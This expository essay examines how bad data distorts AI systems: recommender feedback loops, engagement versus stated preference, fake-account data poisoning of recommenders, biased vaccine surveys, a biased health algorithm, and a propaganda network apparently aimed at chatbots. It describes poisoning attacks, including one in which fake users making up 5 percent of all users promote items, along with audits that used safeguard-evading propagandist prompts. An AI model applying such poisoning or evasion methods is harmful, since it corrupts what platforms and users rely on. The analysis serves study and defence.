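Each round of recommendations determines which videos can gain clicks before the next round of training. Suppose two equally good vaccine videos are ranked first and second by chance. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) approximate the effect of rank *n* on clicks as *n*^(−0.8) in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. By this rule, the second video gets 57 percent as many clicks as the first, so the first gets 64 of their next 100 clicks. If the recommender treats this lead as a sign of quality and moves the second video down to tenth place, the first video's share rises to 86 percent. The click data then seem to be strong evidence that the first video is better, even though the two are equally good.

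Chaney and colleagues simulated such loops with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, adding ten new items every round. They compared recommenders based on popularity, item content, users' friends and patterns in past choices with an ideal recommender that had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item. To measure how alike people's behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who each watched ten videos, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33.

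When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders retrained after every round, choices rose above that level and kept converging, without a matching gain in users' enjoyment. Users who got less out of the system tended to make choices closer to their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, weighting the records reduced the unnecessary similarity and increased enjoyment.

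The simulated users knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value before choosing it. That is more realistic for someone picking a familiar kind of music than for the woman, who can't tell from a title whether a vaccine film is accurate. Because she knows less, she would probably rely more on the ranking, so the loop could be stronger for her. But real users also find videos through friends and search, and they get bored, so the simulation is better evidence that a loop can narrow people's choices than of how much it narrows them.

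Observations of real platforms fit the theory without proving it. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, tweets from early 2023 that had no likes got 88 percent less exposure in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one. The researchers counted the likes weeks after publication, though, so some tweets may have had no likes because the feed had hidden them.

### What people click and what they say they want

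Even if a platform corrected its data for what it did and didn't show people, and knew exactly what each person would click, it still wouldn't know whether they wanted more of the same. Someone may read an insulting post and reply angrily while wishing it had never appeared. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare engagement with stated preference, meaning what people say they want when asked.

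The most careful comparison is an audit of Twitter, now X, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. That February, the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed each participant both sets mixed together in random order, and asked about each tweet's emotions and politics, the participant's own feelings, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

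Comparing the ranked tweets with chronological ones separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow. The table gives the average difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. The difference for anger is 0.47, so if anger followed a normal distribution, the average ranked tweet would express more anger than about 68 percent of the chronological ones.

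| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

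Engagement was some guide to what people wanted. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred those chosen by the ranking. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so someone judging only by time spent would think it served people well on politics too.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, ranking the ones that person had said they wanted above the others. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. It contained about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's ranking did. The researchers found they could avoid much of this by choosing less hostile tweets whenever a person had rated several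 equally.

The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and they answered questions about every tweet, which nobody does in ordinary use. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over up to three months. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about what the ranking selected, and whether people wanted it, than about lasting changes in their beliefs.

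A newer study of X suggests a reason for the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring or security, each post expressed, then compared these with each participant's own ranking of the values. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, posts from accounts that participants followed scored 0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. The promoted values scored lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

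People's reposts and likes mostly fitted their stated values. Their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies scored slightly below zero for fit, perhaps because people reply to posts in order to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, and with reposts counted the same as likes, replies would carry about two thirds of the total. A user who argued with posts she disliked could therefore cause the system to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and their data covered only 961 reactions from 149 people.

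An experiment that changes people's feeds can show what they would lose if a platform relied less on engagement. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the latest posts first. The third demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The university reports that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content and that people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

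### Do buttons and surveys change what people get?

Platforms let users correct a recommender directly. YouTube says its system learns from likes, dislikes and survey answers, among other signals, and it also has buttons for removing a recommendation. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested these controls in August 2022 with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, for up to 30 minutes each, until the topic took up more of its home page. The account then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove the topic, such as disliking videos, deleting them from its history or watching neutral news.

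The "Not interested" button worked best, removing an average of 88 percent of unwanted recommendations from the home page. But no method significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays. Watching videos on the topic had also had little effect there, which suggests that these recommendations depend more on the video than on the viewer. If the woman pressed the button on the cover-up film, similar films might disappear from her home page but still appear beside the next vaccine video she opened.

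Automated accounts press the feedback button every time and do nothing else. Real users may press it on one video and then watch another like it, which gives the recommender contradictory evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a 2022 Mozilla field experiment in which Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button that triggered one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random. "Don't recommend channel" worked best, since later recommendations were least like the ones people had rejected. The volunteers still said that YouTube's controls were generally ineffective. The two studies may disagree about the best button because Liu and colleagues counted videos on a whole topic, while the Mozilla experiment compared new recommendations with the specific videos people had rejected.

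Many people never use the controls. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 percent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, so fewer than half of all respondents had ever used it. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. A platform that learned only from the button would learn from a self-selected minority, as it would with star ratings.

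There is less public evidence about surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict people's answers to survey questions about individual posts and use these predictions in ranking, and that doing so can bring users back more often. The experts know the internal experiments better than outsiders, but they have an interest in presenting their employers' products well. Agreement at a workshop is also weaker evidence than a published experiment.

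### Why surveys can mislead too

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people may give answers that make them look good or that they think the questioner wants. A user might tell a survey that she prefers balanced reporting, then click the most alarming video title on the page. The click may reflect her real wishes as much as the survey answer does, since she may sincerely want to know what the video alleges.

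Survey answers are also scarce. If one view in 500 produces an answer, a video with a thousand views gets two. YouTube fills in the missing answers with a model that has to predict them largely from behaviour, so its predictions can have the same faults as clicks and watch time. The few people who do answer may get tired of answering. Milli and colleagues asked participants about some twenty tweets in a row and excluded anyone who failed an attention test, but they could not rule out that fatigue affected the results.

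Even careful answers can reflect prejudice. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less of their political opponents. They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. People may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but their own political side on reflection as well. If so, asking people what they want would correct the first bias and strengthen the second.

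Surveys of what users value don't measure whether a video is true. A viewer persuaded by a film that a manufacturer hid deaths may sincerely rate it the most valuable thing she saw all week, whether or not the claim is true. Surveys are more useful for finding out whether people regret what they clicked. A platform can combine survey answers with engagement data, since the two tend to go wrong in different ways, and it may not lose much engagement by doing so. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts.

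### How far fake accounts can move recommendations

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when some records come from fake users instead of real people. The researchers trained neural-network recommenders on three public datasets, two of film ratings and one from the music service Last.fm, and added fake users equal to 5 percent of the total. The fake users gave ratings designed to promote one chosen item, and each rated only a limited number of items to avoid standing out. The researchers then counted how many real users were recommended the promoted item.

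On Last.fm, unpopular items reached about 52.6 times more users than before the attack. On the smaller set of film ratings, randomly chosen films reached about 5.5 times more users, even though the attackers prepared the fake ratings without knowing the recommender's design. On the larger set, a promoted film reached 0.99 percent of users. It still reached 0.92 percent when the attackers could see only 30 percent of the real ratings, so keeping most ratings private would have given little protection.

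Large multiples like 52.6 are easier to achieve when almost nobody saw the item before, and an item that reaches one user in a hundred is still far from dominating a platform. On a service with 100 million users, 5 percent would also mean five million accounts. But promoters who want the cover-up film to appear in one kind of search need to influence only the records for that search, where a few thousand accounts might well be 5 percent.

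Huang and colleagues also trained software to recognise fake users by their rating patterns. It caught most of the fake users created by earlier methods but missed about 30 percent of the ones made by their own method. Removing those it caught would cut the share of fake users from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, and the attack still worked. Real platforms might do better, because the experiment used fixed datasets and platforms can also check things like payment details and the age of accounts. The experiment also predates recommenders adapted from language models, such as *PLUM*, so its figures may not apply to them. Huang and colleagues reported the share of fake users, and a further test would be needed to show whether the number of fake users matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents in language models.

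Correcting a log for selection bias can make fake accounts more powerful. In the earlier example, suppose that 20 fake accounts pose as people who are not fans of the channel, and all of them like video A. They barely change the raw log, where approval rises from 82.2 to 82.6 percent. But the weighting counts each of them ten times, because people who are not fans seldom see the video. The weighted estimate rises from 55 to 64 percent, nearly level with video B, although the fake accounts make up only 1 percent of all users. A platform that gives extra weight to underrepresented users therefore needs to be surer than usual that they are real.

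## Deployed systems that learned from bad data

The experiments described so far put known faults into data and measured the damage. In a deployed system, someone first has to notice that the data are wrong, which usually requires comparing them with a second source.

### A survey of 250,000 people that missed by 17 points

In the first months of 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per round, and a panel that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the news site Axios collected about 1,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared all three with the doses that state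 and local offices had reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Answers per round | Error in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | about 9 people |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | about 13 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | about 140 people |

The figures in the last column come from Meng's formula, with the simplifying assumption that half of all adults had had a dose. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for 250,000 answers, so anyone who trusted it would have ruled out the true figure.

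The Facebook survey went wrong mainly because of who answered it. According to *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, Facebook showed an advertisement for the survey to a random sample of its users each day, but those users chose whether to click on it. People with no more than a high-school education make up 39 percent of American adults but were only 21 percent of the survey's sample in late March, even after weighting. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse survey, 39 percent had received a dose, compared with 67 percent of people with postgraduate degrees.

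Education accounts for only part of the error. The Facebook survey's estimate was 11 points too high at the time, and correcting its mix of education groups would have lowered it by about 3 points, assuming each group had the vaccination rate that Household Pulse reported. Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. It could contact only the roughly 81 percent of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address. *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* gives a response rate of 7.4 percent for the round that ended on 10 May 2021. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence also mattered, but neither large survey recorded its respondents' party.

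One of their comparisons separates recruitment from weighting. They took the Axios-Ipsos answers from late March and weighted them only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to those without internet access. That round included only 21 people without internet access, yet leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

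Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. The CDC's count has errors of its own, since some states report late, so the researchers repeated their analysis assuming it was off by 5 or 10 percent. Errors of that size are far too small to explain a 17-point gap.

The Facebook survey's organisers had warned that it was meant for comparing places, groups and periods, and that single estimates needed caution, although they published such estimates themselves. This warning is only a partly convincing defence, because some of the comparisons were also inaccurate. In March, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, but the survey still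 exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The later study *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* used the worldwide version of the survey and found that in India, the bias affected comparisons over time and between men and women less than it affected the overall rate.

Bradley and colleagues measured the error but did not trace it to a particular decision that went wrong. They point out that for a state close to herd immunity, ten points could be the difference between containment and uncontrolled spread. Since June 2021, one other survey has weighted its answers to match the CDC's count, which makes its vaccination figure right by construction but doesn't guarantee that its other answers are accurate. The Facebook survey ended in June 2022. A video platform has no official count to check its own surveys against.

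### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

American health systems use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used program. It reached 70 million patients a year, according to slides on the study hosted by SCAN Health Plan. The program predicted each patient's future costs from records of what their care had already cost, and health systems took a high prediction as a sign of great medical need. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the extra help.

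The researchers had the patients' medical records as well as their scores, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with equal scores. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

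The program predicted costs well, from records that nobody had falsified. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people each need ten appointments, but one lives far from a clinic, can't take time off work, and gets to only six. The billing data correctly record ten and six, and a program trained on them correctly predicts that the person who got to six will cost less next year. It then gives that person lower priority for help with getting care.

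Bills were a poor proxy for need, so more billing records would not have helped. A developer who tested the program against next year's bills would have found it accurate for both groups. The fault showed only when someone compared the program's scores with a different measure of need.

That measure may have been imperfect too. Doctors can diagnose chronic illnesses only in people they see, so patients with little access to care probably have illnesses missing from their records. If so, the true disparity was larger than the study found.

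The company that made the program repeated the analysis on its own national data and got similar results. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test on existing records, this change removed most of the bias. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score, but the difference was 84 percent smaller. The test didn't measure what happened to patients afterwards.

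### Did a propaganda network change what chatbots say?

In both of these cases the people behind the data were honest. Data can also come from dishonest sources, such as the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year.

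Hardly anybody reads the network's sites. One of the main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* adds that the sites have no search function and many obvious mistranslations. The nonprofit inferred that the network was probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods so that large language models pick them up. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since an incompetent operation paid per article would look much the same.

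Such articles can reach a chatbot's answers if a developer includes them in training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. In the second case, the model itself doesn't change, and the answer can improve as soon as the search results do.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit of ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and while posing as a propagandist who wanted help, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent refuted it and 18.22 percent did neither. Fifty-six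 answers linked directly to the network's false stories.

President Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. But when NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three kinds of question, and a third of the questions were posed as if by a propagandist, so the overall rate can't show how often someone asking in good faith would have received a false answer.

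Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions each, four times from England and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers did both, citing a Pravda link as support for the claim.

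The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's claims but asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a yes or no, with an explanation and sources. A question that starts with "why" invites the chatbot to accept that he did. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, such answers counted as refutations, but answers that repeated a claim and only urged caution counted as false. Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, also attributes the difference mostly to method.

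The choice of chatbots seems to matter less. NewsGuard later published rates for individual chatbots in a similar audit in August 2025, and three of the four that Alyukov and colleagues tested averaged 31 percent.

### When the only pages on a subject are false

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, a concept from research on search engines. A data void is a subject that reliable sources barely cover, so poor sources dominate the search results. Many news organisations have examined whether NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, and a chatbot that searches for the answer will find their work. But almost nobody except the propagandists has written about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, so a search for that claim mostly returns pages that make it.

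Their results fit this account. Three of the 13 questions concerned widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to a Pravda site. Links appeared in 20 of the 160 answers to the five questions that matched obscure Pravda stories, and in 14 of the 160 answers about NewsGuard's five claims. Copilot gave 28 of these 34 answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. But Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers, so counting links is a poor way to tell which chatbot misleads people.

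But the study doesn't rule out manipulation. The researchers wrote some of the obscure questions to match stories that existed only on Pravda sites, which made Pravda links likely. They argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything. Yet a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. A false answer could require both a lack of reliable pages and a flood of false ones. Links also show only what a chatbot found by searching. A model trained on false articles might repeat their claims without linking to anything.

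*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on training and covers much larger propaganda efforts. Its six studies together indicate that governments that control their country's media already influence language models through training data. The studies include a search for state-coordinated articles in open training datasets, which found such articles, as well as training experiments, tests of commercial models and a comparison of countries. For example, models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

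The tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. In a later update, Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than older ones. That shows they have memorised more of the phrases, but not that they repeat the claims or treat them as true. A government that controls most of what appears in a language has far more influence than 150 copycat websites, so these findings make grooming plausible but don't show that the Pravda network achieved it.

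Some developers have acted on the danger anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, and cites NewsGuard's one-third figure among the reasons. Removing known sites takes little effort and loses little of value, but it doesn't remove the same stories published elsewhere, and NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new domains. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages cited as sources on Wikipedia and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. A model could therefore still learn the network's claims from Wikipedia even if its developer blocked every Pravda site.

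### What later audits found

NewsGuard's August 2025 audit again found that chatbots repeated false claims in about a third of their answers. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that this was double the rate of a year earlier, and that the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer had dropped from 31 percent to zero because they now searched the web. Part of the doubling therefore came from answering more questions. If the earlier rate was 17.5 percent, the share of given answers that were false still rose, from about 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Correct refutations also rose, from roughly half of all questions to 65 percent.

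*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined which sources four chatbots cited when asked about the war in Ukraine. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) notes that biased and malicious questions drew more Russian sources than neutral ones. In July 2026, Euronews (2026) covered a test of five language models on claims from R-FBI, an outlet under EU sanctions. A month later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test, conducted with NewsGuard, of how chatbots handled claims that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025.

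| Audit | What the questions were about | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | False claim repeated | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | False claim supported | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 (via The Decoder) | False claims in current news | False claim repeated | 35% |
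| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 (via MediaConnect) | 300 questions on Ukraine in five languages | Russian state-attributed content present | 18% |
| Test covered by Euronews, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Answer could serve propaganda | 17% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 false claims from three states | False claim refuted | about 75% |

These figures can't show a trend because nearly every row measures something different. For example, an answer that cites a Russian state outlet to refute it is included in the fourth row's figure but would count as a success in the last row.

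The NPR test is the most informative about practical harm because it compares chatbots with search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) covers six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots failed to challenge false claims less often than the search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page was false. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more than half the time. A person using a chatbot may therefore be better informed than one using a search engine, even if both sometimes get propaganda. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

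Language also affects a model's answers, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models built on the same base but adapted for different languages. The one adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but an audit in English alone could have missed this.

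All of this concerns politics, but a data void could easily form around a new vaccine if, in the first weeks after its approval, some pages promoted an allegation about its manufacturer and none refuted it.

### Why audits of YouTube disagree

Researchers have argued for years about whether YouTube's recommendations lead people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. They can't see the company's logs, so each team has collected its own data, and how they collected it has affected their answers.

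In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) classified nearly 800 political channels and traced which ones YouTube's recommendations led to. They concluded that the recommendations favoured mainstream channels over radical ones. But they collected the recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't see what YouTube would show a person who had been watching radical channels for months.

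In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 automated accounts a history of political viewing and then had them follow recommendations. The recommended videos matched each account's politics but did not become meaningfully more extreme. A growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. This share never exceeded 2.5 percent, yet more than 36 percent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. A small share can reach many users because each user sees many recommendations. If 2.5 percent of recommendations are problematic, independently of one another, a person who sees 18 of them has a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one problematic recommendation.

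Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

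In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept copying what the person watched next, while others followed only recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the people had chosen for themselves, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans.

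This doesn't show that the recommender is harmless. The copied histories already reflect any effect earlier recommendations had on people's tastes, and the experiment can't remove it. YouTube changed its treatment of borderline videos in 2019, so later data are also weak evidence about the period that first caused alarm. Real-user studies have selection bias, because people who let researchers record their browsing may differ from those who refuse. The studies also don't all measure the same outcome, because a partisan news channel is different from an extremist one.

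In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how slanted recommendations affect opinions. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube and used real videos. Making the recommendations more one-sided had little effect on participants' views on policy. The exposure was short, so slow changes over months remain possible.

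Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommender now turns many ordinary viewers into extremists. They are weaker evidence against harm to a small group who already seek out extremist videos. They also provide little evidence about health, where misinformation varies so much with topic and wording that an audit averaged over many subjects could miss a bad result on vaccines.

### What practitioners report

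The people who build AI systems can see faults arise before there is a finished product for outsiders to audit. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on AI for fields such as health and farming. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one of what the paper calls data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes further problems downstream, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a given project.

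Many cascades started when a model trained on tidy data was deployed in the physical world, where cameras shift and dust settles on lenses. Others started when developers had to make decisions about a field they didn't know, or when data passed between organisations with poor documentation. The problems were typically discovered late, sometimes after years, when repairs were expensive. The interviewees said this persisted because people earned publications and promotions for building models but little credit for collecting and checking data. The people who gathered the data, such as health workers who already had full-time jobs, often got nothing for doing it carefully.

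The interviews took place before language models became common, but the problem probably persists. In 2024, Precisely and Drexel University surveyed more than 500 data professionals, and about two thirds said they did not completely trust the data their organisations used for decisions. Precisely sells software for improving data, so it benefits from such answers. Distrust is also a weak measure of data quality, since people who check their data carefully may trust it less than people who never check.

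### How often do such failures happen?

This evidence doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody drew a random sample of AI systems and checked the data behind each. The 92 percent figure comes from people whom researchers chose because they worked in difficult settings, and it counts any cascade, from an expensive delay to an abandoned project.

The well-known cases are a biased sample too. Researchers could expose the flaws in the vaccination surveys because the CDC had counted doses, and those in the health-care program because a hospital had let them see medical records along with the scores. Most systems have no such second source, so their faults are harder to find, which would make the known cases an undercount. But journals and newspapers publish failures more readily than reports that a system's data were fine, which makes failure look more typical than it is. Nobody knows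 which of these two biases is stronger.

We don't know how often people ask chatbots the kind of question that the auditors asked. Suppose a chatbot fails to refute a false claim in a quarter of its answers to such questions. It would then fail in 25 of every million answers if one question in 10,000 is of this kind, but in only one of every four million if one question in a million is. Only the companies have the logs needed to find out how common these questions are, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that they publish summary figures on what people ask.

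A random sample of real answers would not need to be large. If independent checkers examined 3,000 answers drawn at random and found no failures, they could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below one in a thousand. Studying a rare subject, such as one new vaccine, would take far more answers, so it would be better to sample only answers about that subject.

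## Ways of collecting data that can be trusted

A random sample of a chatbot's answers shows how often it fails, because nobody with an interest in the result chose which answers to check. But sampling doesn't protect against someone altering the log before the checkers see it, or against checkers who lie, and each of these problems needs its own method.

| Fault | Method | What can still go wrong |
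|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Random sampling; a second, independent measurement | Some people refuse to answer |
| Tampering with records | Digital signatures and provenance records | The sender lies or makes a mistake |
| Dishonest contributors | Limits on voting rights; robust aggregation | Attackers control many trusted accounts |

### Choosing whom to ask

Random sampling works well only if most of the people chosen answer. Suppose a platform picks 400 viewers of the forty-minute vaccine film at random, 360 answer, and half of those say that the film helped them. Whatever the other 40 would have said, the share of all 400 who would say the film helped lies between 45 and 55 percent. If only 3.8 percent had answered, as in the star survey, the range would be 96 points wide. A platform with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on reminding and paying the people it has already picked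 before it asks anyone else.

A platform can't survey 400 people about each of a hundred million videos, but it can use small random samples to correct the large log it already has, as Schnabel and colleagues did with song ratings.

Sampling doesn't help if everyone's answers share the same error, or if the question measures the wrong thing. Detecting those faults requires a second measurement that is unlikely to fail in the same way, such as the CDC's dose count for the vaccination surveys. A video platform could ask a random sample of viewers a factual question about the vaccine a week later and have doctors mark the answers. The woman who watched 25 minutes of the film would probably fail this test, even though she would count as a success by watch time. The doctors should not see the watch times before marking, because they might be swayed toward the error the test is meant to catch.

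### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes later changes to a record detectable. The sender's software computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the record. It then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the sender should have, to produce the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits both the record and the sender.

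If a medical agency reports 12 cases of a side effect per 100,000 doses, and someone changes the 12 to 120 before the figure reaches the platform, the signature check fails. If an employee of the agency typed 120 by mistake or invented the number, the check succeeds, because it compares the record only with the signature and the key, not with the number of patients who fell ill. The film's promoters can also sign their film, and their signature will be valid.

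A signature helps a platform judge honesty because it ties each record to a sender whose earlier records the platform can examine. Signatures also stop strangers from posing as a reviewer, unless someone steals the reviewer's key. But if the platform estimates a 0.9 probability that the reviewer is honest, a signature doesn't justify raising that estimate.

Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal that a record is missing. A database can expose deletions by including in each new entry the hash of the previous one. Removing an old entry then breaks the chain, provided that outsiders have kept a later hash. But this method doesn't address selection bias at the source, because a hospital that never enters its worst cases still has an unbroken chain.

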